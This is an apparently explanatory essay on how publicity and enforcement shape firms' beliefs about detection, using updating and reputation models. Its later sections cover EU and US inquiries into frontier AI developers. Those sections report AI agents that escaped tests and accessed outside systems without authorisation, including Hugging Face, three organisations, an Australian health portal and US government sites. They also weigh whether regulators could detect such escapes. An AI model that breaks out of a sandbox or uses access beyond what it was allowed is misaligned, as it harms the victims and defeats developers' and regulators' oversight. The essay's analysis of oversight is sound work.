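If the regulator names only firms that settle or lose, a firm has a reason to fight, because winning would keep its name out of the news. If the regulator names firms when it brings charges, winning can't prevent the reputational damage, so settling becomes more attractive. Early naming can therefore save the regulator a contested case, but partly because an innocent firm can no longer protect its reputation by winning. The resulting settlements may also give other firms only weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a company that settles without admitting anything may just have wanted the case to end.

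Publicity can have an even greater effect on firms that the regulator hasn't caught. Many regulators offer a lower penalty, S, to firms that report their own violations. With F for the normal legal penalty and R for the reputational sanction, a firm that cares only about cost will report itself if

S + R < p(F + R)

If the regulator publishes its name, a firm that reports itself is certain to bear the cost of being named (R), while a firm that keeps quiet bears it only if caught. Suppose the chance of being caught (p) is 0.25, the penalty if caught (F) is 50 million and the penalty for a firm that reports itself (S) is 5 million. Without publicity, reporting costs the firm 5 million and keeping quiet costs an expected 12.5 million, so it reports itself. If being named would cost another 20 million, reporting costs 25 million and keeping quiet an expected 17.5 million, so it keeps quiet. In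 this example, publicity discourages self-reporting once R exceeds 10 million.

The threat of being named can lower the true detection probability by discouraging firms from reporting their own violations. Suppose firms commit 100 violations and report 20, and inspectors find one-eighth of the rest, so the regulator learns of 30. If the threat stops 15 of those reports, the regulator learns of only about 17, 5 from reports and 12 from inspections. The chance of being caught would fall by nearly half while other firms read more announcements about violators.

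A regulator could avoid much of this by promising not to name firms that come forward. In the example, the firm would then compare 5 million with 17.5 million, so the threat of publicity would make it more willing to report itself than before. However, customers would not hear about violations that firms had admitted, and a firm could still be exposed by leaks or by its own duty to inform investors.

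Opponents of publishing bank orders have long argued that banks will cooperate less with supervisors if depositors may learn of their problems (Das, Majilla and Tomy, 2023). This is an argument, not a finding, and the growth in American orders after 1989 does little to test it, because bank examiners inspect the books on site and so rely less on banks' cooperation. Losing cooperation would do more harm to a regulator that depends on firms to tell it what went wrong.

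Reports from employees may partly replace those that publicity drives away. The FCA hoped that announcing an investigation would encourage whistleblowers, and an executive who expects a colleague to speak up has a reason to report first. The overall effect of publicity on detection then depends on whether it brings in more reports than it drives away.

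## What changes when the regulated firms are few, large and well informed?

Most of the firms in the studies so far were small, and their regulators oversaw thousands of them. Nuclear operators and frontier AI developers are few enough that a regulator can know each one well, and they can afford lawyers and compliance staff who study the regulator. Whether such a firm learns anything from a published case depends on what it already knew.

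### What a firm can be informed about

A firm can know a lot about the rules, its own conduct or the regulator's ability to detect violations without knowing much about the other two.

Size helps firms most in knowing what the rules require. The owner of a small electroplating firm told Gunningham and colleagues, "I don't know all the rules. I do what I think is right." A manager at a large chemical company called the law "a given". But if a rule is new and vaguely worded, even the best lawyers can't be sure what it requires until a regulator or court applies it, so large firms learn about the rule from the first case, just as small firms do.

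Size can make it harder for a firm to know its own conduct. The owner of the one-man plating shop in Washington saw everything that went down the drain. One of the chemical companies in the same study employed 67,000 people, so its directors had to rely on audits and on managers who may have preferred not to pass on bad news. If such directors read that a competitor's plant falsified its records, they may not know whether one of their own plants does the same.

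Firms learn about detection from their own inspections, from past cases and from hiring the regulator's former staff. This knowledge takes time to build up, so even a wealthy firm has little experience of a regulator that opened last year.

### Long experience and a new regulator

In the updating model, the firm with the prior Beta(1, 9) based its 10 percent estimate on the equivalent of ten violations. A firm with long experience might have the prior Beta(10, 90), the same estimate based on the equivalent of a hundred. Under a new regulator, even an expert firm might have a prior equivalent to only one violation, Beta(0.1, 0.9). The table shows how each firm revises its estimate after learning of one more violation, assuming punishment always follows detection.

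| Prior | Violations it is worth | Estimate after a catch | Estimate after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 90) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 55% | 5% |

The hypothetical firm in the earlier examples complies if it estimates p at more than 20 percent. With the experienced firm's prior, it would take 13 catches in a row to raise the estimate above that level, but under the new regulator it would take only one.

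The first few cases also affect what firms later learn. Suppose the new regulator misses the firm's first three violations and catches the fourth. The firm's estimate falls to 2.5 percent and then rises to 22 percent, so it complies only after four violations. If the regulator had caught the first violation, the estimate would have jumped to 55 percent. The firm would have stopped at once and never found out that the regulator would have missed the next three violations.

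Long experience can also go out of date. The chance of detection is constant in the model, but a regulator may get new powers or a new source of data. The experienced firm's hundred violations are then a poor guide to its present risk, and a case that reveals the change should move its estimate by far more than 0.9 points. Large firms are well placed to notice such a change because they employ people to read the details of cases.

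### When the regulator can watch everyone

For a small workshop, the chance of detection depends mostly on how likely an inspector is to visit. If inspectors visit one site in a hundred each year and recognise 30 percent of the violations at those sites, the annual chance of detection is 0.3 percent. If the same regulator had only five sites, it could visit them all every year, and the chance would be 30 percent. It could then raise that chance only by getting better at recognising violations.

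More inspection visits may not uncover more violations. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of uncovering a violation, ten visits will uncover it 89 percent of the time. But if there are five equally common types of violation and only one leaves a trace in the records inspectors check, ten visits will find the same 20 percent of violations as one visit. To judge their own risk of detection, other firms therefore need to know how the regulator recognised a violation, and they learn little about that from news of the penalty alone.

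A regulator that oversees only a few firms has few cases to publicise. If five firms each commit one violation every two years and the regulator catches a tenth of the violations, it will have a case to publish about once every four years. Between cases, firms that want to know their risk have to look at other evidence, such as which specialists the regulator hires and what data it asks for.

Much of this evidence is private. Outsiders typically can't observe what bank supervisors do, as Kleymenova and Tomy note in *Spillover Effects of Bank Enforcement Actions*, their description of a research project on the peers of sanctioned banks. But a supervised firm hears its own supervisors' questions, and it may share a law firm with its competitors. The lawyers can't reveal another client's secrets, but they can start giving all their clients more cautious advice. By the time the regulator announces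 a penalty, the other firms may already know most of what is in the announcement.

Anonymous notices do little to hide a firm's identity in an industry with few firms. Suppose a regulator announces that it is investigating one of five companies, without naming it. The four that aren't involved can say so publicly, which exposes the fifth if it stays silent. Statistics have the same weakness. If a regulator reports that one of three firms failed an audit, each firm that passed knows that one of the other two failed.

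Each firm also has more reason to fight the regulator, in court or through politicians. Suppose weaker rules would save an industry 100 million in total, and a campaign to weaken them would cost 10 million. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, each would save 0.1 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. In an industry of five, each would save 20 million, so any one of them would pay for it alone. A large firm may therefore respond to a penalty by spending money on changing the law, even if the same penalty would lead smaller firms to comply.

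### Why punish an early violation at a loss?

A contested case against a large company can cost a regulator more than the fine brings in. Two papers from 1982 explain why it may still be worth bringing, by analysing a similar problem faced by monopolists. A monopolist can punish a new competitor by cutting prices sharply, but this costs the monopolist more than sharing the market would. The price cut makes sense only if it deters later competitors.

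The economist Reinhard Selten showed that, in a simple model, a monopolist can't deter later competitors by fighting earlier ones. When the last possible competitor arrives, the monopolist has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. The second-last competitor can see that a fight would have no effect on the last one, so it isn't deterred either. The same argument applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first.

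*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a small doubt about the monopolist's motives changes this result. If competitors think there is a slight chance that the monopolist gains from fighting, even a monopolist that doesn't gain will fight early on to keep them believing it might.

We can apply Kreps and Wilson's model to a regulator by treating each chance a firm has to openly break a rule as a possible new competitor. A strong regulator would rather punish a violation than let it go, while a weak one would rather avoid the cost of a case. In their worked example, firms start out believing there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator is strong, and a firm violates if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 50 percent. Their formulas give the results below, which assume that no firm has openly broken a rule yet.

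| Occasions left, including this one | Chance that a weak regulator punishes | Chance of punishment as the firm sees it | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | Complies |
| 4 | 78% | 80% | Complies |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | Violates |

When there are a hundred occasions to break the rules, firms comply on the first 97, although they are 90 percent sure that the regulator is weak. They know that even a weak regulator would punish them to deter the many violations that could follow.

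The value of a reputation for toughness depends on how often the regulator can use it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find that a monopolist will pay more for its reputation if it expects more challenges and cares more about the future. Kreps and Wilson get the same result with a single competitor that has repeated chances to enter, so the monopolist doesn't need many opponents. A regulator that will oversee five companies for twenty years has good reason to be tough at the start. It has less reason if it expects the legislature to abolish it in two years, and companies that expect the same will be less afraid of it.

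A regulator with a strong reputation may have almost no cases to publish. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as competitors' doubts about the monopolist become very small, the chance that it has to fight approaches zero, but its reputation still keeps some competitors out. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an empty list of penalties means that firms are too afraid to break the rules or that the regulator can't detect violations.

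That ambiguity points to a limit of both models, which assume that the monopolist always notices when a competitor enters its market. The monopolist's reputation therefore concerns only its willingness to fight. Similarly, a regulator's reputation for toughness raises the perceived chance of punishment after detection, but it does not deter a firm that expects to go undetected.

### What a retreat teaches

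If the regulator in this model lets a single violation go, firms conclude that it is weak and never change their minds. Kreps and Wilson admit that this is partly an assumption, because early in the game nobody expects even a weak regulator to back down, so there is no correct way to interpret it if one does. But the regulator's incentive to be tough depends on firms drawing a harsh conclusion. In the tally model, one more unpunished violation lowers the experienced firm's estimate of the chance of getting caught only from 10 to 9.9 percent. The models differ because firms use the tally to estimate how often violators get caught, while firms in Kreps and Wilson's model are trying to infer what kind of regulator they face.

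Even a strong regulator sometimes drops a case because the evidence is poor. Suppose a strong regulator drops 20 percent of its cases and a weak one drops 80 percent, and a firm initially thinks its regulator is equally likely to be either. After one dropped case, the firm puts the chance that the regulator is strong at 20 percent. After two, it is about 6 percent. Dropped cases lower the firm's estimate much more here than under the tally, but one success after the first dropped case would bring it back to 50 percent.

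Other firms draw different lessons from a dropped case depending on why the regulator dropped it. They learn little about its willingness to punish them if it explains that a witness withdrew, but if it drops the case after the company complains to a minister, they learn that complaining works. Publicity makes dropping a case more damaging to the regulator in both situations, so it may announce only the cases it is sure of winning.

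A large company may have its own reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the monopolist faces one competitor repeatedly, and neither is sure how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even when each is almost certain to lose money in the short run. A company might therefore spend 30 million contesting a fine of 10 million. If it loses but the regulator then decides not to bring four similar cases, the company is 10 million better off.

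Few small firms deal with a regulator often enough to make this worthwhile. The manager of a small chemical company told Gunningham and colleagues that a big company's legal department "could stall the legal action for years", which his own firm couldn't afford to do.

Milgrom and Roberts give an example of a large company that may have learned from a few conflicts with a competitor. When Procter & Gamble began selling Folger's coffee in the eastern United States, fierce price wars broke out with the established brand, Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts think these may well have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. This is an anecdote, and a regulator's willingness to pursue a difficult case is harder for firms to observe than a price war.

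### What large chemical companies said

The best direct comparison of large and small firms comes from Gunningham and colleagues' interviews with 17 electroplaters and 17 chemical companies. The electroplaters were small, with a median of 32 employees, and 60 percent of them saw only two choices, to comply or to close down. The chemical companies varied much more in size, and the table divides them at 1,000 employees.

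| What the chemical companies said | Smaller companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing about penalties elsewhere motivates us (when asked directly) | 6 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Penalties could put us out of business | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
| Reputation or publicity helped to improve the industry | 2 of 9 | 6 of 8 |

No chemical company of any size said that a penalty elsewhere had led it to take a particular environmental measure.

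Large companies worried mainly about the reputational sanction (R in the earlier formula) and hardly at all about the fine itself (F). One manager called the fines minimal but feared that the public would think the plant was badly run and that neighbours would no longer want it there. Local opposition can delay permits or block an expansion, which may cost a big plant far more than any fine.

Penalties elsewhere made little impression on the large companies. As in the precise-prior example, they may have learned almost nothing from one more case because they had dealt with environmental regulators for decades. The managers gave a different reason. Most large companies said they did more than the law required, and a company well within its limits has little to fear from inspectors, whatever it believes about detection. The interviews can't separate these explanations because the interviewers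 didn't ask companies to estimate the chance of being caught.

Even large companies may have had inaccurate beliefs about detection. They tended to think that regulators watched them closely while small firms got away with violations, and small firms thought the reverse. At least one group must have been wrong, despite long experience.

The sample also calls for caution, because it has only eight companies and many others that the researchers approached did not take part. A manager who runs an environmental programme may prefer to credit the company's values rather than its fear of punishment. Some companies implied that they would never have reached their current standards without heavy inspection in the past. Gunningham and colleagues say they don't know whether large companies would respond more to regulation if they were short of money.

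Other evidence suggests that large firms do react to enforcement news. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, larger firms were more likely to have acted after hearing of a penalty elsewhere, and in the Dominican Republic they responded more strongly to warnings about prison and exposure. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the interviews. A large company has staff who can review its procedures whenever a case appears, even if nobody there is frightened. The Dominican messages warned the firm about its own return, so they were harder to dismiss than a fine on another firm.

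Large companies are generally unconcerned about penalties, but prison may be an exception, because a company can't serve a jail sentence for a manager. One employee of a large chemical company said a training course on new regulations had stressed that plant managers are responsible for violations even if they don't know about them.

### The price of bread

Price-fixing usually requires agreement among a few sellers, so it offers some evidence about concentrated industries. *Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (Block, Nold and Sidak, 1980) studied the markup on white bread in 20 American cities from 1965 to 1976. After the Justice Department brought a price-fixing case against bakers in one city, markups fell in neighbouring cities too.

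The threat of private lawsuits explained most of this effect. Customers who have paid a price set by collusion can bring a class action and claim three times their loss. The earlier version of the paper, Block, Nold and Sidak (1978), divided the department's cases into those before and after the first class action against bakeries. The earlier cases had no detectable effect on markups, while the later ones reduced them significantly.

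In both periods, a prosecution showed that the department could detect price-fixing. If bakers had mainly feared detection, the early cases should have worked as well. But the likely cost of being caught had risen, since all but one of the class actions followed a government case. Block and colleagues found no significant increase in criminal fines, and they found that the price controls of the early 1970s didn't account for the result.

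Even a weak outcome in court led customers to sue. In 15 of the 17 government cases, the defendants accepted punishment without admitting guilt. Customers' lawyers took such a plea as a sign that they had a good chance of winning, and every class action that followed a government case and that a court allowed to proceed ended in a settlement.

Events in two later years give a rough test of whether bakers responded to the threat of lawsuits. In 1974, the Supreme Court made class actions more expensive by requiring whoever brings one to pay for notifying every identifiable class member, and bread markups then rose. In 1976, nearly 800,000 Arizona households won a settlement from bakeries, and Congress allowed state attorneys general to sue on behalf of consumers. Markups seem to have fallen that year, but the estimates in the 1978 version aren't statistically significant. The evidence from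 both years is weak because other national changes in those years could have affected bread prices.

In the theory behind the study, firms choose how much to violate, which corrects the assumption in the examples so far that a firm either complies or violates. Block and colleagues assume that a higher markup attracts more complaints and so makes detection more likely. Bakers who fix prices will then choose a price between the competitive price and what they could charge if nobody enforced the law. More enforcement lowers the markup but may not end the conspiracy. A large company with many ways to cut corners could respond similarly, by violating a little less.

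### Shared reputations and limited fines

In some concentrated industries, one firm's failure hurts all the others. Gunningham and colleagues compare chemical companies with the nuclear operators in Joseph Rees's 1994 study, who were "hostages of each other" after the accident at Three Mile Island. The chemical industry's equivalent was the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care.

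Firms in this position have a reason to care about a competitor's violation even if they are sure nobody will catch their own. They may press the competitor to improve, or share information about what went wrong. They may also have a reason to help it keep the violation quiet, since publicity would hurt them all. It is hard to judge from the interviews how much self-regulation achieved. Seven of the 17 chemical companies gave Responsible Care some credit for the industry's progress, but companies rarely mentioned it when explaining why they had taken a particular measure.

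Banks are in a similar position, since a published order against one can unsettle depositors at its neighbours. A neighbouring bank that then becomes more careful may be trying to reassure its depositors rather than its regulator. A study of peer banks would need to separate these motives to show whether beliefs about detection had changed.

A data-protection fine on a very large technology company can look enormous and still be smaller than what the company earned from the violation. Suppose a company gains 2 billion from misusing personal data, the highest possible fine is 500 million and bad publicity would cost another 300 million. The company would break the law even if it were certain to be caught, because it would gain more than the 800 million it would lose. Publishing the fine could weaken deterrence if competitors had expected a larger one. A record fine by itself is therefore no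 evidence that other large companies will comply.

### Which earlier findings carry over?

The study of American paper mills probably applies best to these firms. Each authority oversaw only about nine mills on average, so it could know each one, and because the mills reported their own pollution, detection didn't depend on where an inspector went. The mills' response to a single fine is close to what the reputation models predict. But in Kreps and Wilson's model a reputation lasts until the regulator backs down, while the effect on the mills seemed to fade after a year. It may have faded because officials changed or because the fine was partly a reminder, or the second-year estimate, which was imprecise, may have been too low.

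Evidence that firms exploit gaps in monitoring should also apply here, and the problem may be worse because a large company with specialists on its staff is better equipped than a Ugandan seller or an American city to find out what a regulator measures. Theories about whether to announce inspections remain useful if applied to what the regulator checks instead of where it goes. A regulator that inspects all five companies every year can still avoid telling them in advance which records it will ask for.

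Employees' reports should matter at least as much in a large company if the violation requires many people to cooperate. Companies can reduce the risk of a report by telling fewer people, but this also makes some violations harder to carry out.

Spillovers as large as those among taxpayers wouldn't occur in an industry with few firms. The American visits had a large total effect because each tax preparer had so many other clients. In an industry of five firms, a case against one can influence only four others, and they probably follow each other's cases closely anyway. Johnson's finding that one OSHA press release had the same effect as 210 inspections wouldn't apply either, because it counts the responses of many workplaces within 50 km. His explanation might still apply to a large company that depends on skilled workers who could easily find jobs elsewhere. But distance from the publicised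 violator would then matter less than whether those workers heard the news and cared about it.

Small Uruguayan firms estimated their chance of an audit at more than three times the true figure. A regulator shouldn't count on such a large error from companies with decades of records and good lawyers, but those companies have no records on a new regulator. They could overestimate its abilities as badly as the Uruguayan owners did, or underestimate them, and they would learn which from its first cases.

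## What have frontier AI developers learned from enforcement so far?

Frontier AI developers have so far had no EU fines to learn from, only requests for information. In early December 2026, the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings might begin that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

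The requests come under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Office held private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as still the Office's first choice, with formal powers available where talks are not enough. Much of what a developer knows about the Office therefore comes from talks that its competitors do not hear.

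### From thirty unnamed companies to two names

Sources differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th, so the briefing may have used the date of her post.

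The Commission said that more than 30 companies had received requests, but it did not name them. Mondaq's briefing describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. The other asked about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the briefing does not give the number of recipients. Borak's report applies the figure of 30 to requests on all these subjects. If the briefing is right, the figure in the headlines mostly reflected missing training-data summaries and had little to do with that summer's hacking incidents.

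In October, Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. The names can't have surprised many people, since the industry is small and both companies had admitted in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

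The Office later asked both companies about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it had sent these questions the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The questions covered how many incidents had happened, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Bloomberg's sources, however, date the questions to October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company and reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

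Some news reports made the Commission's action sound more advanced than it was. The summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU is "investigating" the two companies. But AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that a request for information is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. A competitor who read only the headlines could overestimate how close the Commission was to punishing anyone.

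### Must a developer answer?

The Office's first requests for information are binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A model provider "shall supply the information requested" (European Commission, *Article 91*), and the Commission can fine one that fails to comply or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 101*). Mondaq's briefing states that companies have no obligation to answer a simple request, but that passage concerns AI systems, the products built on top of models. Different articles of the Act cover the models themselves.

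The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The limit is the same whether the developer breaks a safety rule or ignores a request.

A developer that wants to conceal something could stay silent or send a misleading answer. The Office is certain to notice silence, but it will notice a misleading answer only if it has another source, such as an employee, a victim or a document from an earlier dialogue. How much a request reveals therefore depends partly on whether the developer thinks the Office could check the answer.

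Any fine would take a while. The European Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the developer, which then has at least 21 days to respond in writing under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can restrict a model sooner than it can fine the developer. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. It needs only a provisional finding that the developer broke the law. If the model would have earned €100 million a week, a ten-week delay would cost the developer €1 billion, more than the €600 million maximum fine in the example above. A developer that considers only fines would therefore underestimate its expected sanction.

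### When a model escapes from a test

The incidents happened while developers were testing their models. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

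According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although the Act contains exemptions for research. The official says the rules start to apply when the model gets out, which a victim may notice. Under the argument reported by Bloomberg, a developer could break the law through a poor risk assessment even if the model never escaped, which outsiders would find much harder to detect.

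The timing may also give lawyers something to dispute. When the attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, the rules for general-purpose models already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

This uncertainty can weaken deterrence even if a developer expects the regulator to detect an escape. Suppose a developer sees a 90 percent chance that the Office will learn of an escape, and a 50 percent chance that it will then punish the developer if the Act applies. The combined probability, p, is 45 percent. If the developer thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the courts will accept the Commission's reading of the Act, p falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent. The hypothetical firm in the earlier examples complied only if p was above 20 percent, so it would take the risk. A ruling that the Act covers escaped models would return p to 45 percent and lead the firm to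 comply, even though detection would be no more likely.

### American inquiries

On 30 September 2026, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026).

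If Axios is right, that disclosure did not trigger the inquiry, so competitors shouldn't treat the inquiry as proof that reporting an incident leads the FTC to investigate. An industry-wide inquiry is also weak evidence that the agency has found a violation at any particular company. But it shows every developer that the agency is interested, which could raise their estimates of the chance of detection even if no case follows.

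US states may become another source of information about developers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects certain employees who raise concerns about serious risks. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several states were also investigating. A developer that reports an incident to one regulator therefore has to consider whether another will ask why it wasn't told.

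### How could a regulator find out?

A violation by an AI developer could come to light in several ways, and most of them depend on someone outside the regulator.

| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's incident reports | Serious incidents, with details that only the developer has | The developer can report only what it has noticed |
| Requests for information | Internal documents and explanations | The regulator has to know what to ask |
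| The regulator's own model evaluations | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | A test of the model may not show how the developer behaved earlier |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Poor testing, or a gap between policy and practice | They may depend on the developer for access and work |
| Whistleblowers | Ignored warnings, skipped tests and false records | Employees may fear retaliation or may not know the rules |
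| Complaints from customers and the public | Missing documents and problems with released products | Few outsiders can see what happens before release |
| Victims | Intrusions and other harm | They may not know which company's model was responsible |
| The press | Events that companies or officials have not disclosed | Reporters need a source |

The Office launched several of these channels when its powers began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a whistleblower tool, a public complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The Office promises to treat the information confidentially, which should help it receive reports, but competitors may never learn how a case began as a result.

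Incident reports have an unusual weakness in this industry. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing. She also said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

Suppose a developer's models escape from tests 100 times, and the developer notices 60 of the escapes and reports 48. If outsiders reveal a quarter of those it doesn't report, the regulator learns of 61. If the developer reported all 60 it noticed, the regulator would learn of 70. If it instead noticed 90 and still reported four-fifths of them, the regulator would learn of 79. In this example, the regulator would learn of more escapes if the developer improved its monitoring than if it reported every escape it already notices.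 But a developer that fears publicity may prefer not to monitor too closely, because it has to report the serious incidents it finds.

The Office could gather its own evidence by evaluating models. In May 2026, before its powers began, it depended on developers to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access. The Commission can now demand access, including to a model's source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

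The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do. That makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests to prepare for, whereas American counties knew which days the pollution monitors would run.

The AI Office needs skilled staff to use these powers. Before August, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people might still be enough to follow a handful of developers closely, if they had the right expertise.

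The Office has also appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, and has a panel of 60 independent experts who can ask the Commission to send a request for information. Developers can see these appointments and may learn more from them than from the number of letters the Office has sent.

### Who found the incidents of 2026?

The table covers four publicised incidents. The Commission has not found a breach of the AI Act in any of them, so they show how events come to light but are not evidence of how often regulators catch violators.

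| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that dated back to April | Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | OpenAI told Australia weeks after learning of it |
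| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites over the summer | OpenAI disclosed the activity in September |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and news coverage. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Associated Press covered the probing of government websites in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

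No regulator made the discovery in any of these accounts. The best evidence that someone outside the developer can do so comes from Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack within days, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But a victim can notice an attack without being able to tell who carried it out, and Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't show whether anyone would have identified OpenAI if OpenAI had stayed silent. If victims noticed 80 percent of such attacks and someone traced half of those to the right developer, only 40 percent of all attacks would be traced to the company responsible.

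Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack. News of OpenAI's problem may have prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, much as penalties elsewhere prompted American manufacturers to review their routines, but Anthropic could already have been looking. According to KultureGeek, a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given the model real internet access. Outside evaluators can therefore contribute to the kind of problem they are meant to find.

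The Medicare incident raises a different concern because OpenAI knew about the access for weeks before the Australian government did.

Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Punto Informatico reported her speech without saying who discovered them. A list of known incidents omits those that nobody noticed or that a developer kept quiet, and the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

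### What could a competitor conclude?

The conclusions below are inferences from public events. None of those events measures what developers' managers actually believe about detection.

The Office wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data, which gives other companies good reason to expect it to notice a missing public document. Anyone can check whether a company has published its summary, so the true probability of detection for this kind of violation is probably close to 100 percent.

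An attack on another organisation is also fairly likely to attract attention, because the victim has its own records and a reason to examine them. A competitor has much less reason to expect anyone to discover a skipped risk assessment, or an escape that harmed nobody outside the company. An employee or a well-targeted request for information could reveal those violations, but the incidents in the table offer little evidence that this would happen.

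A developer's own history may influence it more than these headlines. Suppose a developer with the Beta(1, 9) prior has had ten small escapes that no outsider noticed. Its estimate that outsiders will notice the next one falls from 10 to 5 percent. Adding Hugging Face as one noticed escape raises the estimate to 2/21, or 9.5 percent. A competitor with no escapes of its own would raise its estimate from 10 to 18 percent after the same news. If the developer with ten unnoticed escapes thinks they differ from the Hugging Face case because they had no victim, it may barely revise its estimate.

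The requests are weaker evidence that the Commission will punish what it finds. Sending letters takes little effort, so even a regulator that intended to avoid a fight could have sent them. Formal proceedings would be better evidence of resolve, especially against American companies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg reports that the investigations could increase tensions over this. As with a dropped case, the lesson competitors drew from a delay would depend on whether the Commission was still examining the replies or had given in to American pressure.

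Competitors with similar undisclosed incidents may also decide that disclosure invites trouble, since Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions and the Commission later named it and began planning proceedings against it. Staying silent would be a large risk, because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents and the Commission can punish misleading replies. But the law does not clearly promise a lower fine for coming forward. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a violation and any commitments the company has made. It does not mention self-reporting.

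### Did developers respond to the incidents or to enforcement?

OpenAI made its first big change before the AI Office sent its first formal requests, so the requests can't have caused it. On 18 August, the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Mätzler dates the requests to six days later. OpenAI did know that the Office had gained its powers on 2 August, and it may have privately discussed its agents' recent break-in at another company with officials. But the break-in alone was reason enough to pause the training.

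It is harder to tell what prompted Anthropic's changes. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. This was a week after the requests and a month after Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions. Both could have influenced the company, but the measures dealt directly with the kind of testing that had gone wrong.

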